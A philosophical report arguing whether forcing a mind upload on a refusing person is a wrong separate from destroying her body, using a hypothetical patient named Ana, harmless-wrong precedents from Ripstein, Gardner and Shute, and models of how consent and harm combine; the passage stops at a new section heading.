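# Forced transfer of a mind as a wrong distinct from destroying a body

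## What a forced transfer is

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure that scans a person's brain in fine detail and runs a working model of it, an emulation, on a computer. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) says the key question for anyone considering the procedure is whether she would survive it, which he divides into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be her. A forced transfer, which moves a person's mind from one physical basis to another without her valid consent, also raises a moral question. Most people will immediately say that it is wrong, but it is harder to explain why if the mind arrives undamaged, and harder still if one sets aside the destruction of the body left behind.

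Take Ana, a competent adult. A clinic offers to upload her. She understands the offer and refuses it. The staff anaesthetise her anyway, scan her brain and start the emulation, and she wakes in a computer with her memories and abilities as they were and her life going as well as it did before. In the basic version of the case the scan destroys her brain. (To say that "she" wakes there assumes that the upload is Ana, which some theories of survival deny.)

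Some of Ana's complaints are easy to explain. The staff drugged her after she had said no, and then they destroyed her brain. If they had botched the scan and erased ten years of her memories, she could complain about that too. Does she also have a complaint just because they moved her mind when she had refused, apart from what they did to her body and any damage to her mind?

The assumption that Ana is no worse off rules out the easiest explanation of the wrong, which is that the clinic left her worse off. To rule this out, the assumption has to be strong. Ana must do as well in the computer as she would have done had the clinic left her alone, not just as well as she was doing the day before the scan. If her life in her body was about to improve, her life as an upload must improve by as much. If she wakes up furious, her fury counts against her wellbeing and something else has to make up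 for it. A real forced upload would almost certainly not meet this condition.

### Terms

- *Substrate*: the physical thing a mind runs on. Ana's first substrate is her brain and her second is a computer.
- *Harm*: making someone worse off than she would otherwise have been. A surgeon who carelessly cuts a nerve in a patient's hand harms her.
- *Wronging*: treating someone in a way that gives her a justified complaint, whether or not she is harmed. A man who secretly reads his sister's diary and puts it back wrongs her, even if her life goes on exactly as it would have.
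- *Infringement* and *violation*: an infringement is any act against a right, and a violation is an infringement without sufficient justification. A passer-by who smashes a car window to free a child from the heat infringes the owner's right, while a thief who smashes it to take a bag violates that right.
- *Personal autonomy*: a person's authority to decide matters that are hers to decide, above all what others may do with her body and mind. A competent patient exercises it when she turns down an operation that her doctors recommend.

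In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, a paper on the wrongs that developers might do to brain emulations and advanced AI systems, Bradley and Saad (2025) use "harm" more broadly, to mean harming someone's interests, broadly understood. On a broad enough reading, Ana has an interest in deciding where her mind runs, so the clinic harmed her by setting back that interest, however well her life goes afterwards. This reading would rule out a harmless forced transfer by definition. This report uses the narrower meaning to leave that question open.

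Bradley and Saad also assume that there can be wrongs without harms, as when someone takes undue moral risks that happen not to result in harm. A clinic that took such a risk with Ana's mind would have wronged her even if no harm resulted. So we suppose too that the procedure is reliable and that the staff know it is. Otherwise her complaint might be about the risk and have little to do with the transfer.

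The weak point in the definition of autonomy is the phrase "hers to decide". Nobody has authority over everything that affects her mind. A shopkeeper who rearranges his window changes what passers-by think about, and he does not need their permission. So Ana's refusal does not by itself show that the clinic wronged her. Someone who thinks it did also has to show that the substrate of her mind is among the matters on which her refusal is decisive. Even that would establish only that the clinic infringed her right. Whether it also violated the right depends on what reasons it had.

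### Four procedures

Someone could "upload" Ana in several quite different ways. Chalmers describes destructive, gradual and non-destructive uploading, and a fourth case arises when the mind already runs on a computer.

The procedure in the basic case is a *destructive scan*, and neuroscientists already carry out most of its steps on small animals and pieces of tissue. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence. Researchers first record the activity of the living brain. They then fix the brain chemically to preserve its structure, remove it, and cut it into sections that are often just tens of nanometres thick. They image the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then use the resulting map to build a network on a computer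 and tune it against the recordings.

Ana's old substrate is gone before the new one starts. By ordinary biological standards, her body dies at the fixing stage, and nothing runs her mind from then until someone switches on the emulation. The gap could be long, since Chalmers allows for "delayed uploading", in which activation comes some time after the scan.

A map of the wiring in Ana's brain would not be enough to transfer her mind intact. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, examines such claims using a fly-brain model from 2024. The modellers took from the map only which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. Another model predicted the chemical type of each synapse (the contact point between two neurons).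 They gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Anyone who assumes that Ana's transfer is harmless must also assume that someone has filled all such gaps correctly for her particular brain.

In the technical sense, the clinic has only copied information from Ana's brain and used it to set up a computer. No part of her brain is in the computer, but this does not show that Ana stayed behind. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) points out that the word "copy" in "scan-and-copy" describes what happens to data and leaves open whether the person survives. The phrase "moving a mind" describes the result that the transfer is supposed to have, and no step in the laboratory corresponds to it.

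*Gradual replacement* reaches the same end in small steps. In the version Chalmers describes, a tiny device enters the brain, attaches itself to one neuron and learns to simulate that neuron's behaviour and connections. Once the simulation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron, perhaps sending the processing to a computer by radio. The procedure repeats until none of the original neurons is left, which may take hours or years. A complete brain and a complete upload never exist at the same time.

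Gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are both technically copying, the first a neuron at a time and the second all at once. Yet according to *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, the popular view is that the person survives gradual replacement, while scan-and-copy kills her and produces somebody new, even if both procedures end in exactly the same physical brain.

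Chalmers notes that a person undergoing gradual replacement need not notice it if she cannot see or hear the process. This matters more when the transfer is forced. A clinic could in principle transfer Ana over several months while she went to work and saw her friends, with no anaesthetic and no waking up somewhere strange. If she has a complaint in this case, it cannot be based on anything she felt.

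A *non-destructive copy* leaves the brain as it was. It would require brain imaging fine enough to record individual synapses at work from outside the skull, and Chalmers saw no sign that such technology was coming soon. In his example, a man called Dave is scanned, and there are then two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. BioDave will naturally think of himself as the original and of DigiDave as at best a branching copy, and it is natural to hold that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends.

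If that is right, a clinic that does this to Ana has forcibly copied her, which does not meet the definition of a forced transfer, because she goes home in her own body. The case is still useful because Ana refuses but her brain is not destroyed. Ana can object that someone copied her mind without permission. The upload may also have a complaint, since it remembers refusing as clearly as she does and is the one who woke up in the computer.

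*Migration* here means moving a mind that already runs on one computer to another. (Chalmers also uses the word for moving a mind from a brain to a computer.) Here too the process is copying followed by deletion. An operator saves the mind's state, copies it to the second computer, starts the mind there and deletes it from the first. The first computer can remain undamaged and be reused. Suppose that Ana, now an upload, refuses to leave the machine she is on and the operator migrates her anyway. Whatever is wrong with that, it cannot be the destruction of a brain.

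Forced transfer of a mind is hypothetical for humans. Zanichelli and colleagues found meaningful progress toward whole-brain emulation only in small organisms, and the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre. The Carboncopies Foundation wrote in *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) that no one yet has a validated working model of any brain, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

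### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about uploading often confuse three claims: that uploading is impossible, that uploading people who want it is bad, and that uploading people who refuse is bad. In one online discussion, a commenter objected that an essay against uploading had mixed these claims together, though they were very different topics. The essay's author replied that the problems form a stack, in which an approximate solution to a lower one makes the ones above it harder. That may be a fair description of the engineering, but the commenter was right that "possible" and "good" can combine in all four ways without contradiction.

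Researchers disagree about the prospects for uploading. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect a human brain to be emulated eventually, probably in a few decades. Bradley and Saad write that fine-grained emulations may not be feasible for decades, "if ever". Even if uploading turns out to be impossible and nobody is ever in Ana's position, the clinic in the story may still have done something wrong. Moral philosophers often use impossible cases to find out which feature of an ordinary act makes it wrong.

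The second claim is about volunteers. The essay raises concerns, for instance, that nobody could verify that an upload had succeeded and that whoever ran the servers could mistreat the minds on them. These concerns are serious, but they would apply to a willing person as much as to Ana, so they cannot explain what difference her refusal makes. They also don't arise in her case as described, because her mind arrives intact and her life goes well.

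The commenter called the remaining claim, about people who refuse, uncontroversial. One person's word is weak evidence of a consensus. Still, none of the other replies defended forcing anyone, although most of them were about whether uploading could work at all. One commenter expected to upgrade their own body beyond biology within decades but wanted everyone else to be able to keep the human form. Someone can think that uploading is possible, preserves the person and would improve most lives, and still condemn what the clinic did to Ana.

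People can agree on that verdict and still disagree about why it is right. Anyone who holds what Chalmers calls the pessimistic view, that destructive uploading is a form of death, can say that the clinic killed Ana. In a different online exchange, a participant who thought he would survive being destructively scanned and copied was asked whether he had any problem with doing this to people by force. He said he did, because he wanted to respect people's stated wishes and their informed choices about their continued existence. He added that denying people access to destructive scanning also interferes with those wishes and choices.

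Two people can condemn the same act for very different reasons, and so may disagree when the case changes. If the wrong is killing, a non-destructive copy doesn't wrong Ana in that way, because she leaves the clinic alive. If the wrong is trespass on her body, it seems to be absent when an operator moves her from one machine to another, unless a computer can count as a body. In both cases, someone still overrides her refusal. But anyone who thinks that is the whole wrong has to explain why this particular refusal matters so much, and may have to agree with the man in the exchange that a clinic that turns a volunteer away also does something wrong.

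## How a wrong can exist without harm

To show that a wrong doesn't need a harm, philosophers usually describe an act that harms nobody and ask whether the person on the receiving end still has a complaint. Applied to Ana, the argument goes like this:

1. A forced transfer can leave Ana no worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. Ana would still have a complaint against the clinic.
3. Had she validly consented, with everything else the same, she would have no complaint.
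4. So the missing consent grounds her complaint.

The first three claims do not strictly entail the fourth. They describe two cases that differ only in consent, and only one involves a complaint. The fourth claim is the most obvious explanation of that difference, but it also assumes that the clinic, unlike the shopkeeper rearranging his window, needed consent.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Someone who believes that every wrong is a harm will deny it, so its defenders start with cases unrelated to uploading, where the claim is easier to accept.

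### Harmless acts that seem wrong

Douglas (2025), in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, imagines a doctor who injects him with a vaccine without his consent and without his noticing. The vaccine works and has no side effects, and the doctor's motives are beyond reproach. Douglas holds that the doctor still infringes his right against interference with his body, though the infringement may be justified enough not to be a violation. The injection leaves him better off, so harm cannot explain any complaint he may have.

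A reader who doesn't share this reaction may find another of Douglas's cases more convincing. Farad is asleep in a friend's flat, and his blood contains so much oxygen that it is damaging his organs. His friend Edith, without entering the room, sucks out most of the oxygen in it. His blood oxygen falls and his organs recover. Douglas points out that Edith had good reason to get Farad's consent beforehand, and he suggests that this is because acting without it would be a trespass. It seems that she should ask him even if she already knows everything relevant, and in that case the reason can't be that he might know something about his health that she doesn't.

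In the best-known example of a harmless wrong, from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, a man enters a woman's home without permission, naps in her bed and leaves. He touches no one, nobody ever finds out, and the nap has no discernible effects. *Beyond the Harm Principle* (Ripstein 2006) uses the case to argue that liberals should give up John Stuart Mill's harm principle, on which society may exercise power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others. Ripstein argues that the principle cannot account for a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want to prohibit. He replaces it with a "sovereignty principle", named after Mill's own line, "Over himself, over his body and mind, the individual is sovereign." This suggests that the man wronged the owner by making a decision that was hers to make.

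Mill's sentence covers the mind as well as the body, which helps Ana, but it only asserts that she is sovereign over her mind. Ripstein later wrote of a person's "authority" over her body and property instead of her sovereignty, and Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, finds a gap in how he introduces it. Even if nobody else is generally in charge of you, it does not follow that you are, because perhaps nobody is. Most people would agree that the clinic has no authority to decide where Ana's mind runs. But her refusal binds the clinic only if she has that authority herself, which needs further argument.

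Ripstein holds that someone who touches an unconscious person co-opts her powers. Tadros (2011) finds this odd, since a person in a coma surely lacks the power to do anything. The same doubt applies to Ana, whom the staff anaesthetised before they scanned her. Tadros still thinks that a sound account of what the state may criminalise must draw on both harm and interference with sovereignty, as independent ideas. Some critics of Mill go further and, as *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) describes their position, argue that an account that includes sovereignty doesn't need harm at all. That seems too strong for forced transfers, since a botched scan would give Ana more to complain about.

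In *The Wrongness of Rape*, Gardner and Shute (2000) argue that a wrong can exist without harm. In their example, a man rapes an unconscious woman, leaves no injury or other trace, and dies by coincidence as he leaves the house. Neither she nor anyone else ever learns of it, and her life goes on as it would have otherwise. Gardner and Shute hold that he still wronged her, and conclude that the harm rape does cannot be what makes it wrong. They do not deny that rape usually does harm, sometimes terrible harm, or that the harm makes the wrong worse.

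Gardner and Shute support this by considering victims who do know what happened to them. A rape victim's distress is reasonable, they argue, because it responds to a wrong that the rapist had already done. If rape were wrong only because of the distress it causes, she would have no wrong to be distressed about and her distress would be irrational, a conclusion they think insults her. The same argument can be made about Ana's anger when she wakes in the computer. If her anger is a reasonable response and not just shock, the clinic must have wronged her before she felt anything. However, a critic can say that Ana's anger is understandable but misplaced, which hardly anyone would say about a rape victim's distress.

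*Rethinking the wrong of rape* (2021) objects that Gardner and Shute's example is not harmless in the way they suppose. According to the paper, they rely on an outdated conception of trauma, which confuses a victim's later evaluation of what happened with her nervous system's automatic response to a threat. Gardner wrote in a later essay that he and Shute had designed the case to leave its victim without trauma. An author can stipulate that, but readers may be unable to imagine it. The vaccine and nap examples avoid this problem because readers can picture them without setting aside a likely trauma.

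Gardner and Shute also point out that a lack of consent cannot explain why some nonconsensual acts are so much worse than others. Shaking someone's hand or stripping their wallpaper is innocent with their consent and wrong without it, and the same is true of much more serious acts. Even if the argument about Ana succeeds, it does not show whether forcing a transfer on her is closer to forcing a handshake on her or to something far worse.

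### What the precedents show about Ana

Ana's complaint is in one respect stronger than those of the secretly vaccinated patient and the homeowner, because she refused and they never had the chance to.

It is weaker in another respect. The precedents concern a body or a home, and almost everyone grants people some authority over those. The clinic interfered with Ana's body too, so anyone persuaded by the vaccine case should agree that it wronged her when the needle went in, however well things turned out. But that could be her whole complaint. The precedents don't show that she has a further complaint about the transfer of her mind. To find out, we would need to compare cases that involve the same bodily interference and differ only in the transfer.

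Most people think it is worse to upload someone who refuses than someone who agrees, but this reaction is hard to interpret. It might mean that the missing consent is a wrong on its own, or that missing consent makes harms worse but makes no moral difference where there is no harm.

### Adding and multiplying

Two formulas show the difference. Let *W* be how seriously an act wrongs someone and *H* how much it harms her, and let *N* be 0 if she validly consented and 1 if she did not. The numbers are arbitrary.

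- Additive model: *W* = *H* + 10*N*. Missing consent adds ten units of wrongness.
- Multiplicative model: *W* = *H* × (1 + *N*). Missing consent doubles whatever wrongness the harm produces.

| Harm | Consent | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | given | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | missing | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | given | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | missing | 30 | 40 |
| 0 | given | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | missing | 10 | 0 |

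When a transfer does ten units of harm, it is twice as wrong without consent as with it under both models. When it does no harm, Ana has a complaint of ten units under the additive model and none under the multiplicative model.

In practice, only the harmless case distinguishes the models. They also differ in the rows with twenty units of harm, where one gives 30 and the other 40, but to use those rows we would have to judge whether a forced transfer with that much harm is exactly twice as wrong as a voluntary one or one and a half times as wrong. Nobody can measure wrongness that finely. If we can only rank harms as larger or smaller, the harmful cases are even less useful. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so an additive model that measures harm on a logarithmic scale can reproduce any ranking of harmful acts that the multiplicative model produces. Zero has no logarithm, so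 this doesn't work for the harmless case, where we only have to judge whether Ana has any complaint at all.

The worry behind the two models comes from Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988), which criticizes an argument by James Rachels about killing and letting die. In Rachels's example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks that Jones behaves no better than Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

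According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan objects that the inference assumes that a factor that matters anywhere must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This in turn assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor, and Kagan asks why it should be a sum rather than a product or some other function. Frances Kamm similarly holds that a property can have different effects in different contexts.

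This objection does not undermine the claim that there can be a wrong without harm, because one convincing case is enough to establish that. But even if a harmless forced transfer wrongs Ana by ten units, it does not follow that every damaging forced transfer contains the same ten units plus the damage. Missing consent might count for more or less alongside a serious harm. Likewise, someone who decided that consent makes no difference in the harmless case could not conclude that it makes no difference when the scan goes wrong.

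Neither formula is right. Both give a score of ten to a boxer who agrees to a fight and loses ten units of wellbeing in it, yet his opponent has not wronged him. Consent seems to cancel the complaint. The formula *W* = *N* × (*H* + 10) allows for this, since it gives zero when the person consents and the harm plus ten when she doesn't. It multiplies, and it still gives Ana a complaint when the harm is zero. So a defender of harmless wrongs can accept that consent works by multiplication, as long as it multiplies something in addition to harm.

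The vaccine case raises another problem for the multiplicative model. If the vaccine's benefit counts as a harm of minus five, the injection scores minus five with consent and minus ten without it, so on the model the doctor does better by vaccinating secretly. To avoid this, a defender of the model has to say that missing consent doubles harms but not benefits. The secret vaccination then isn't wrong at all, but Douglas holds that it is.

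Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, suspects that less depends on addition than philosophers have thought. He is writing about the value of states of affairs, but the point may also apply to wrongness. If the value of *X* and *Y* together were always the value of *X* plus the value of *Y*, then "*X* and *X*", which is just *X*, would have twice the value of *X*. That is possible only if the value of *X* is zero, so this naive rule makes everything worthless. The mistake is to count overlapping parts twice, and Brown shows that a version without the double counting places almost no constraint on how we evaluate whole situations. It even allows Kant's view that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when he is vicious, a standard example of values that are not additive. If wrongness is similar, arguing about the correct formula in the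 abstract will not settle much, and we have to judge whole cases, such as the harmless forced transfer, first.

### Is overriding a wish already a harm?

On desire theories of wellbeing, a person's life goes better the more she gets what she wants. Ana wanted to stay in her brain, and the clinic transferred her to a computer anyway. So the transfer seems to have harmed her, even if she enjoys every day of her life there, and a forced transfer without harm seems impossible.

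Forcing the transfer on Ana might still not harm her, because harm depends on her life as a whole, and the transfer might satisfy enough of her other desires to make up for the frustrated wish. The critic can then reply that Ana's complaint is about the one respect in which she is worse off. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, a paper on the limits of the criminal law, notes that on the widest view of harm, being worse off in any respect for any length of time counts as harm.

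To answer this, we need one case in which a transfer frustrates a person's wish but has their consent, and another in which it lacks consent but frustrates no wish. Ben dislikes the idea of living in a computer and badly wants to keep his body. But his wife has already uploaded, and after long thought he agrees to join her. He understands the procedure and nobody pressures him. The transfer frustrates his wish to keep his body just as it frustrated Ana's, but he has no complaint against the clinic. Carla has never thought about uploading and has no wish either way. The clinic transfers her one night without asking. This frustrates no desire of hers, but she still seems to have a complaint.

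A desire theorist can contest both cases. She might say that Ben wanted on balance to go, which is plausible, so the argument has to rest mainly on Carla's case. She might also say that Carla surely had a general wish that nobody do such things to her without asking. Carla probably did, but the natural explanation is that she regards such decisions as hers. In that case, her wish rests on the idea that she has authority over the matter and cannot be the source of that authority, just as a victim's distress cannot be what made the act wrong. We can also stipulate that Carla is so easygoing that she lacks even this general wish. Some people may then be less confident that the clinic wronged her, perhaps because questions about what belongs to whom are less settled for minds than for beds and arms.

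One could also widen the definition of harm. Edwards quotes Joseph Raz, who holds that one harms a person by making him worse off than he was or than he is entitled to be. On this definition, the clinic harmed Ana if she was entitled to stay in her brain. But then the harm can't explain the wrong, because we have to know what she was entitled to before we can say she was harmed. Gardner and Shute ask what anyone would gain by adjusting the account of harm to cover their own example. In Ana's case the answer seems to be nothing, since we would still have to explain why the clinic needed her permission.

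### Hidden risk

Perhaps nobody really believes that the harmless cases are harmless. The homeowner might have come back early and found a stranger napping in her bed. Edwards suggests that the napper arguably creates an unjustified risk, because even a tiny risk is unjustifiable if the possible harm is great and there is little or no reason to take the risk. This explanation would fit forced uploads much better than naps, because the possible harm includes the loss of someone's whole mind, and a reader told that the procedure is reliable may still doubt it.

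A volunteer runs the same risk as Ana and has no complaint about it, so risk alone doesn't explain the wrong. The critic needs to claim that a risk wrongs people who have not agreed to bear it. This fits the nap and the forced upload quite well, but it fits the vaccine less well. The doctor lowers his patient's overall risk, so it is hard to see how the patient could complain of danger.

Ana's case can take the same form. Living in a body is risky too, and we can suppose that her chance of serious damage over the next year was higher in her brain than in the transfer and the computer combined. The clinic has then made her safer, but it still seems to have made a decision it had no right to make. The critic can insist that people are entitled to choose their own risks, even the larger ones, but this makes Ana's complaint depend on her authority over the choice.

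### A useful rule with nothing behind it

Consequentialists, who hold that right and wrong depend only on outcomes, have a better explanation. A society does well if its members feel strongly that they must not interfere with other people's bodies, homes and minds without permission. People who believe their interference is harmless are often mistaken, and people who want to interfere are bad judges of whether it is. So it is better to teach the rule without an exception for harmless cases. Someone brought up on it will recoil from the secret vaccination and from Ana's clinic, even when an author stipulates that they cause no harm. On this account, the reaction is useful but doesn't show that either act is wrong.

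Edwards shows how a rule against harmless acts can prevent harm. He compares a world that prohibits all trespass with one that prohibits only harmful trespass. In the more permissive world, some people will enter houses they wrongly believe to be empty. Some owners will spend more on security, and others who can't afford to will enjoy their homes less. His argument extends to uploading. If clinics could transfer anyone they expected to benefit, some would misjudge who would benefit, and people would have reason to fear every anaesthetic.

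Edwards accepts that the harmless trespasser wrongs the owner, and argues only that a harm principle can still allow the law to punish him. He also explains how a harmless act can be wrong because of harms elsewhere. An expert driver who speeds on an empty road endangers nobody, but a general speed limit prevents accidents among drivers who overrate their skill. If the limit is morally justified, even the expert does wrong by breaking it. On this version of the consequentialist explanation, the clinic does act wrongly, because of what would happen to other people without the rule.

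Edwards reports a standard objection that explanations of this kind give the wrong sort of reason. Ripstein and the legal philosopher Antony Duff both make this objection about the criminal law. Ana's complaint is that the clinic moved *her* after she had refused, not that it weakened the protection of future patients. Gardner and Shute say something similar about contracts. People who break contracts tend to erode a practice on which everyone relies, but the breach is wrong because it breaks a voluntary obligation.

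Gardner's comments on Ripstein suggest a way to combine the two. He defends wide property rights on the ground that the whole system produces less waste, caprice and cruelty than the alternatives. Within that system, an owner generally decides what others may do with her property, even if she decides foolishly. Someone could defend authority over one's own mind in the same way, by arguing that things go better when people have it. Ana's refusal would then settle the matter, and her complaint would be that the clinic ignored it. A follower of Ripstein would reject that justification but agree about how the clinic wronged Ana.

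The stricter consequentialist says that a truly harmless case involves no wrong at all. Further examples won't move her, because she expects us to react to each new one in the same way. But her view implies that the secretly vaccinated patient has no complaint, and neither does the woman in Gardner and Shute's example. Most people would sooner doubt a general theory than accept what it implies about that woman. This objection, however, relies on the intuition that the consequentialist distrusts. The argument from harmless cases should therefore persuade people who are more confident about the cases than about consequentialism, but it gives a convinced consequentialist little reason to change her mind.

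### What experiments have measured

Psychologists could at least test whether people judge as the argument assumes. An experiment could describe a transfer with the same outcome to every participant and vary only whether the person transferred had agreed to it. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on mind uploading.

Existing studies examine who approves of mind upload. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021) describes an online survey of 1,007 people by Michael Laakasuo's team. Participants gave their views on mind upload, responded to 12 morally ambiguous dilemmas, and completed measures of dark personality traits and disgust sensitivity. People with strong utilitarian preferences, who would sacrifice an individual for the greater good, tended to accept uploading more. So did people high in Machiavellianism,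 even after the researchers controlled for utilitarian preferences. Psychopathic traits were only weakly associated with approval. The survey measured approval of uploading in general, so it doesn't show whether utilitarians would also be readier to upload people by force.

An earlier study, quoted in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, found that older people condemned uploading more than younger people did, and that familiarity with science fiction also seemed to matter. Its stories were about a scientist who loses his body in the upload, apparently by his own choice, so people's condemnation of him doesn't show what difference it makes when someone refuses.

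A better design would need four groups: a harmless transfer with consent, a harmless transfer without consent, and a transfer that destroys some memories, with and without consent. If people judge roughly as the additive model describes, they will condemn the forced transfer more than the voluntary one whether or not memories are lost. If the multiplicative model is closer, they will do so only when memories are lost. The researchers should also ask participants how likely they thought the "harmless" procedure was to have caused damage, because people who doubt that it was harmless are reacting to risk. Even a clear result would not give a consequentialist reason to change her view, since she already expects people to condemn the harmless forced transfer.

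## Whether moving a mind and destroying a body are two wrongs

In the basic case, the clinic moves Ana's mind and destroys her brain in a single operation, so it is hard to tell how much of her complaint is about each. We can separate them by varying whether Ana agreed to the transfer and whether the clinic destroys her old body or keeps it alive.

It takes some care to construct the case in which the clinic moves Ana against her will and her body survives unharmed. If her brain carries on as before, she goes home and the clinic has only copied her. If the clinic wipes her brain to prevent this, it has damaged her body. So suppose that the staff halt all activity in her brain with a drug that does no damage, read its structure from outside the skull, and start the emulation. Machines keep her body alive, and the staff could restart the brain at any time. Ana's mind now runs only on the computer.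 (As before, this assumes that the upload is Ana.)

| | The clinic destroys the old body | The clinic keeps the old body alive |
|---|---|---|
| Ana agreed to the transfer | She asked for the move and agreed that the clinic would destroy her body afterwards. She has no complaint. | She asked for the move, and the clinic stores her body as she wished. She has no complaint. |
| Ana refused the transfer | This is the basic case. She can complain about the move and about the destruction of her brain and body. | Her body lies dormant and undamaged. She can complain about the move, and about what the staff did to her body to carry it out. |

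Ana has no complaint in the upper row because she consented. *Sovereignty and Consent* calls the principle behind this the Volenti Maxim: nobody is harmed or wronged by what she consents to. The claim about harm is doubtful, as the boxer's case shows, but the table relies only on the claim about wronging.

If Ana chooses the transfer and the clinic destroys her body as agreed, the destruction doesn't wrong her, and she may care little about the body. If she refuses and the clinic transfers her anyway but doesn't destroy her body, she is in a computer against her will. Any complaint she has about that can't be about losing her body.

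But Ana can also complain about the drug, and that might be her whole complaint. To test this, compare two cases. In the first, the staff halt Ana's brain against her will and leave it dormant for a month. In the second, they do the same but also run her mind on a computer during that month. Ana loses less in the second case, because she has a month of life that she misses in the first. But only in the second can she object that the clinic decided where she would spend the month. Someone who thinks that only the body matters could reply that the staff's purpose makes the bodily interference worse, as pinning a man's arm is worse if you do it to pick his pocket. So the comparison supports a separate complaint about the move but doesn't prove it.

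The table shows whether Ana agreed to the transfer, but not whether she agreed to the destruction of her body. Suppose she asks for the transfer but tells the clinic to keep her body in case she wants to go back, and a technician has it cremated. She has no complaint about the move, but she has a serious one about the body. (She could also complain if the clinic secretly kept her body after she had asked them to destroy it.) We need the *cremated body* case to show that the destruction can wrong her when the move does not.

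### Three senses of "distinct"

Someone who says that forced transfer is a distinct wrong might mean that it is wrong for a different reason than destroying a body, that it can happen without destroying a body, or that doing both is worse than only destroying the body. These claims are independent. A man who steals from his neighbour on Monday and again on Tuesday has wronged her twice, and each theft could have happened without the other, but both are wrong for the same reason. An attempt to commit a crime can be a crime even if it fails, but if it succeeds, we do not normally count the attempt as an additional crime.

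The table best supports the claim that each wrong can happen without the other. When Ana refuses and the clinic keeps her body, she has been moved but her body has not been destroyed. In the case of the cremated body, the reverse is true. Anyone who accepts both complaints should therefore accept the claim.

The table gives less support to the claim that the two acts are wrong for different reasons. It shows that destruction cannot be what makes the move wrong, but both acts might still be wrong for one deeper reason, such as that the clinic made a decision that belonged to Ana.

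Whether the transfer makes the wrong worse is harder to judge than it seems. One way to judge it is to compare destroying Ana's brain alone with destroying it and also transferring her mind. If the clinic destroys her brain and never starts an emulation, she is dead. Starting the emulation makes what the clinic does far less bad, assuming she survives in it, so on this comparison the transfer seems to make the wrong less serious.

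A fair comparison has to keep Ana alive in both cases. In the case of the cremated body, she survives as an upload and loses a body she wanted to keep. The same is true in the basic case, but there she had also refused the transfer. If the basic case is worse, as it seems to be, the forced move adds something to the loss of the body. For the reason Kagan gives, we can't assume that it adds exactly as much as it would alone. The loss of the body may also make the move more serious by leaving Ana no body to return to.

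### Consent, remedies and culprits

If moving Ana's mind and destroying her body are separate wrongs, we would expect her to be able to permit either act without permitting the other. She can agree to the move and refuse the destruction, as she does when she asks the clinic to keep her body. She can also permit only the destruction. She might want to die and agree to let researchers slice and scan her brain, on condition that nobody ever runs the scan. If they run it anyway, they have ignored her refusal even though they treated her body as she allowed.

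The man who objected to forced scanning in an online exchange, although he expected to survive being scanned and copied, also raised a similar case. In it, someone who wants to stop existing has themselves destructively scanned, and he then builds a perfect duplicate from the scan. He asked whether this would violate the person's wishes. He expected his opponent to say no, because the opponent did not believe that a duplicate would be the same person. The opponent said "maybe". The opponent agreed that the scan would have carried out the person's wish to die, but asked whether anyone had sought permission to make copies. So even someone who thinks that a destructive scan is simply death can think that copying may need separate permission.

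With a destructive scanner, Ana cannot sensibly agree to the scan while refusing to let it destroy her brain. That is a limit of the equipment, which a better scanner could remove. A more serious problem is that people can divide their consent almost indefinitely. A host can let a guest into the kitchen but not the bedroom, and into the bedroom but not the wardrobe. An intruder who enters all three has not obviously committed three wrongs. Being able to consent to one thing and refuse another shows that they could be separate wrongs, but it doesn't settle how many wrongs there are.

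The remedies also seem to differ. If the clinic moved Ana and kept her body, it can offer to restart her brain with her new memories added. If it cremated her body after a transfer she wanted, it doesn't owe her a return, which is impossible anyway, but it should compensate her or provide a new body. In the basic case the clinic might owe her both remedies, but it can't restart a brain it has destroyed. It could grow a copy of her old body and move her mind into it. This would partly address both complaints, though she might well object that the copy is not the body she lost.

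Ana must be free to refuse the offer to return her. After a few years as an upload, she may have a job and friends in the computer and no wish to leave. If the clinic moves her back without asking, that is a second forced transfer, even if it is meant to make up for the first.

Different remedies are weaker evidence of two wrongs than they appear. Remedies depend on what the victim lost as well as on how he was wronged, and one wrong can cause several losses. For example, someone who punches a man once in the face may have to pay for both dental work and new glasses.

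Different people could commit the two wrongs. One clinic could move Ana against her will and leave her body dormant, and an unconnected hospital could later destroy the body. Ana would then have a complaint against each, and neither could defend itself by pointing to the other. It would be odd if she had less to complain about because one organisation did both. Two people can also share a single wrong, as when one holds a victim still and the other stabs him, so two culprits don't always mean two wrongs. There are two only if each culprit would have done wrong even if the other had behaved well.

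The clinic passes this test because it moved Ana before the hospital did anything. If the clinic had left her alone, she would still have been using her brain, and the hospital would have killed her by destroying it. Because the clinic had already moved her, the hospital destroyed a body she was not using. The hospital did wrong either way, but the clinic's wrong made the hospital's much less serious. So even if there are two wrongs here, we can't weigh one without knowing about the other.

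The wrongs are even harder to assign when two people divide the work of a destructive scan. Suppose one technician slices and images Ana's brain, and another starts the emulation a year later. The first has destroyed her body. The second found her already gone and brought her back, so he looks more like a rescuer than a culprit. The clinic carried out the forced transfer by planning both steps, and neither technician performed it alone. Ana's complaint about the move is therefore mainly against whoever made that plan.

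### The merger rule for kidnapping

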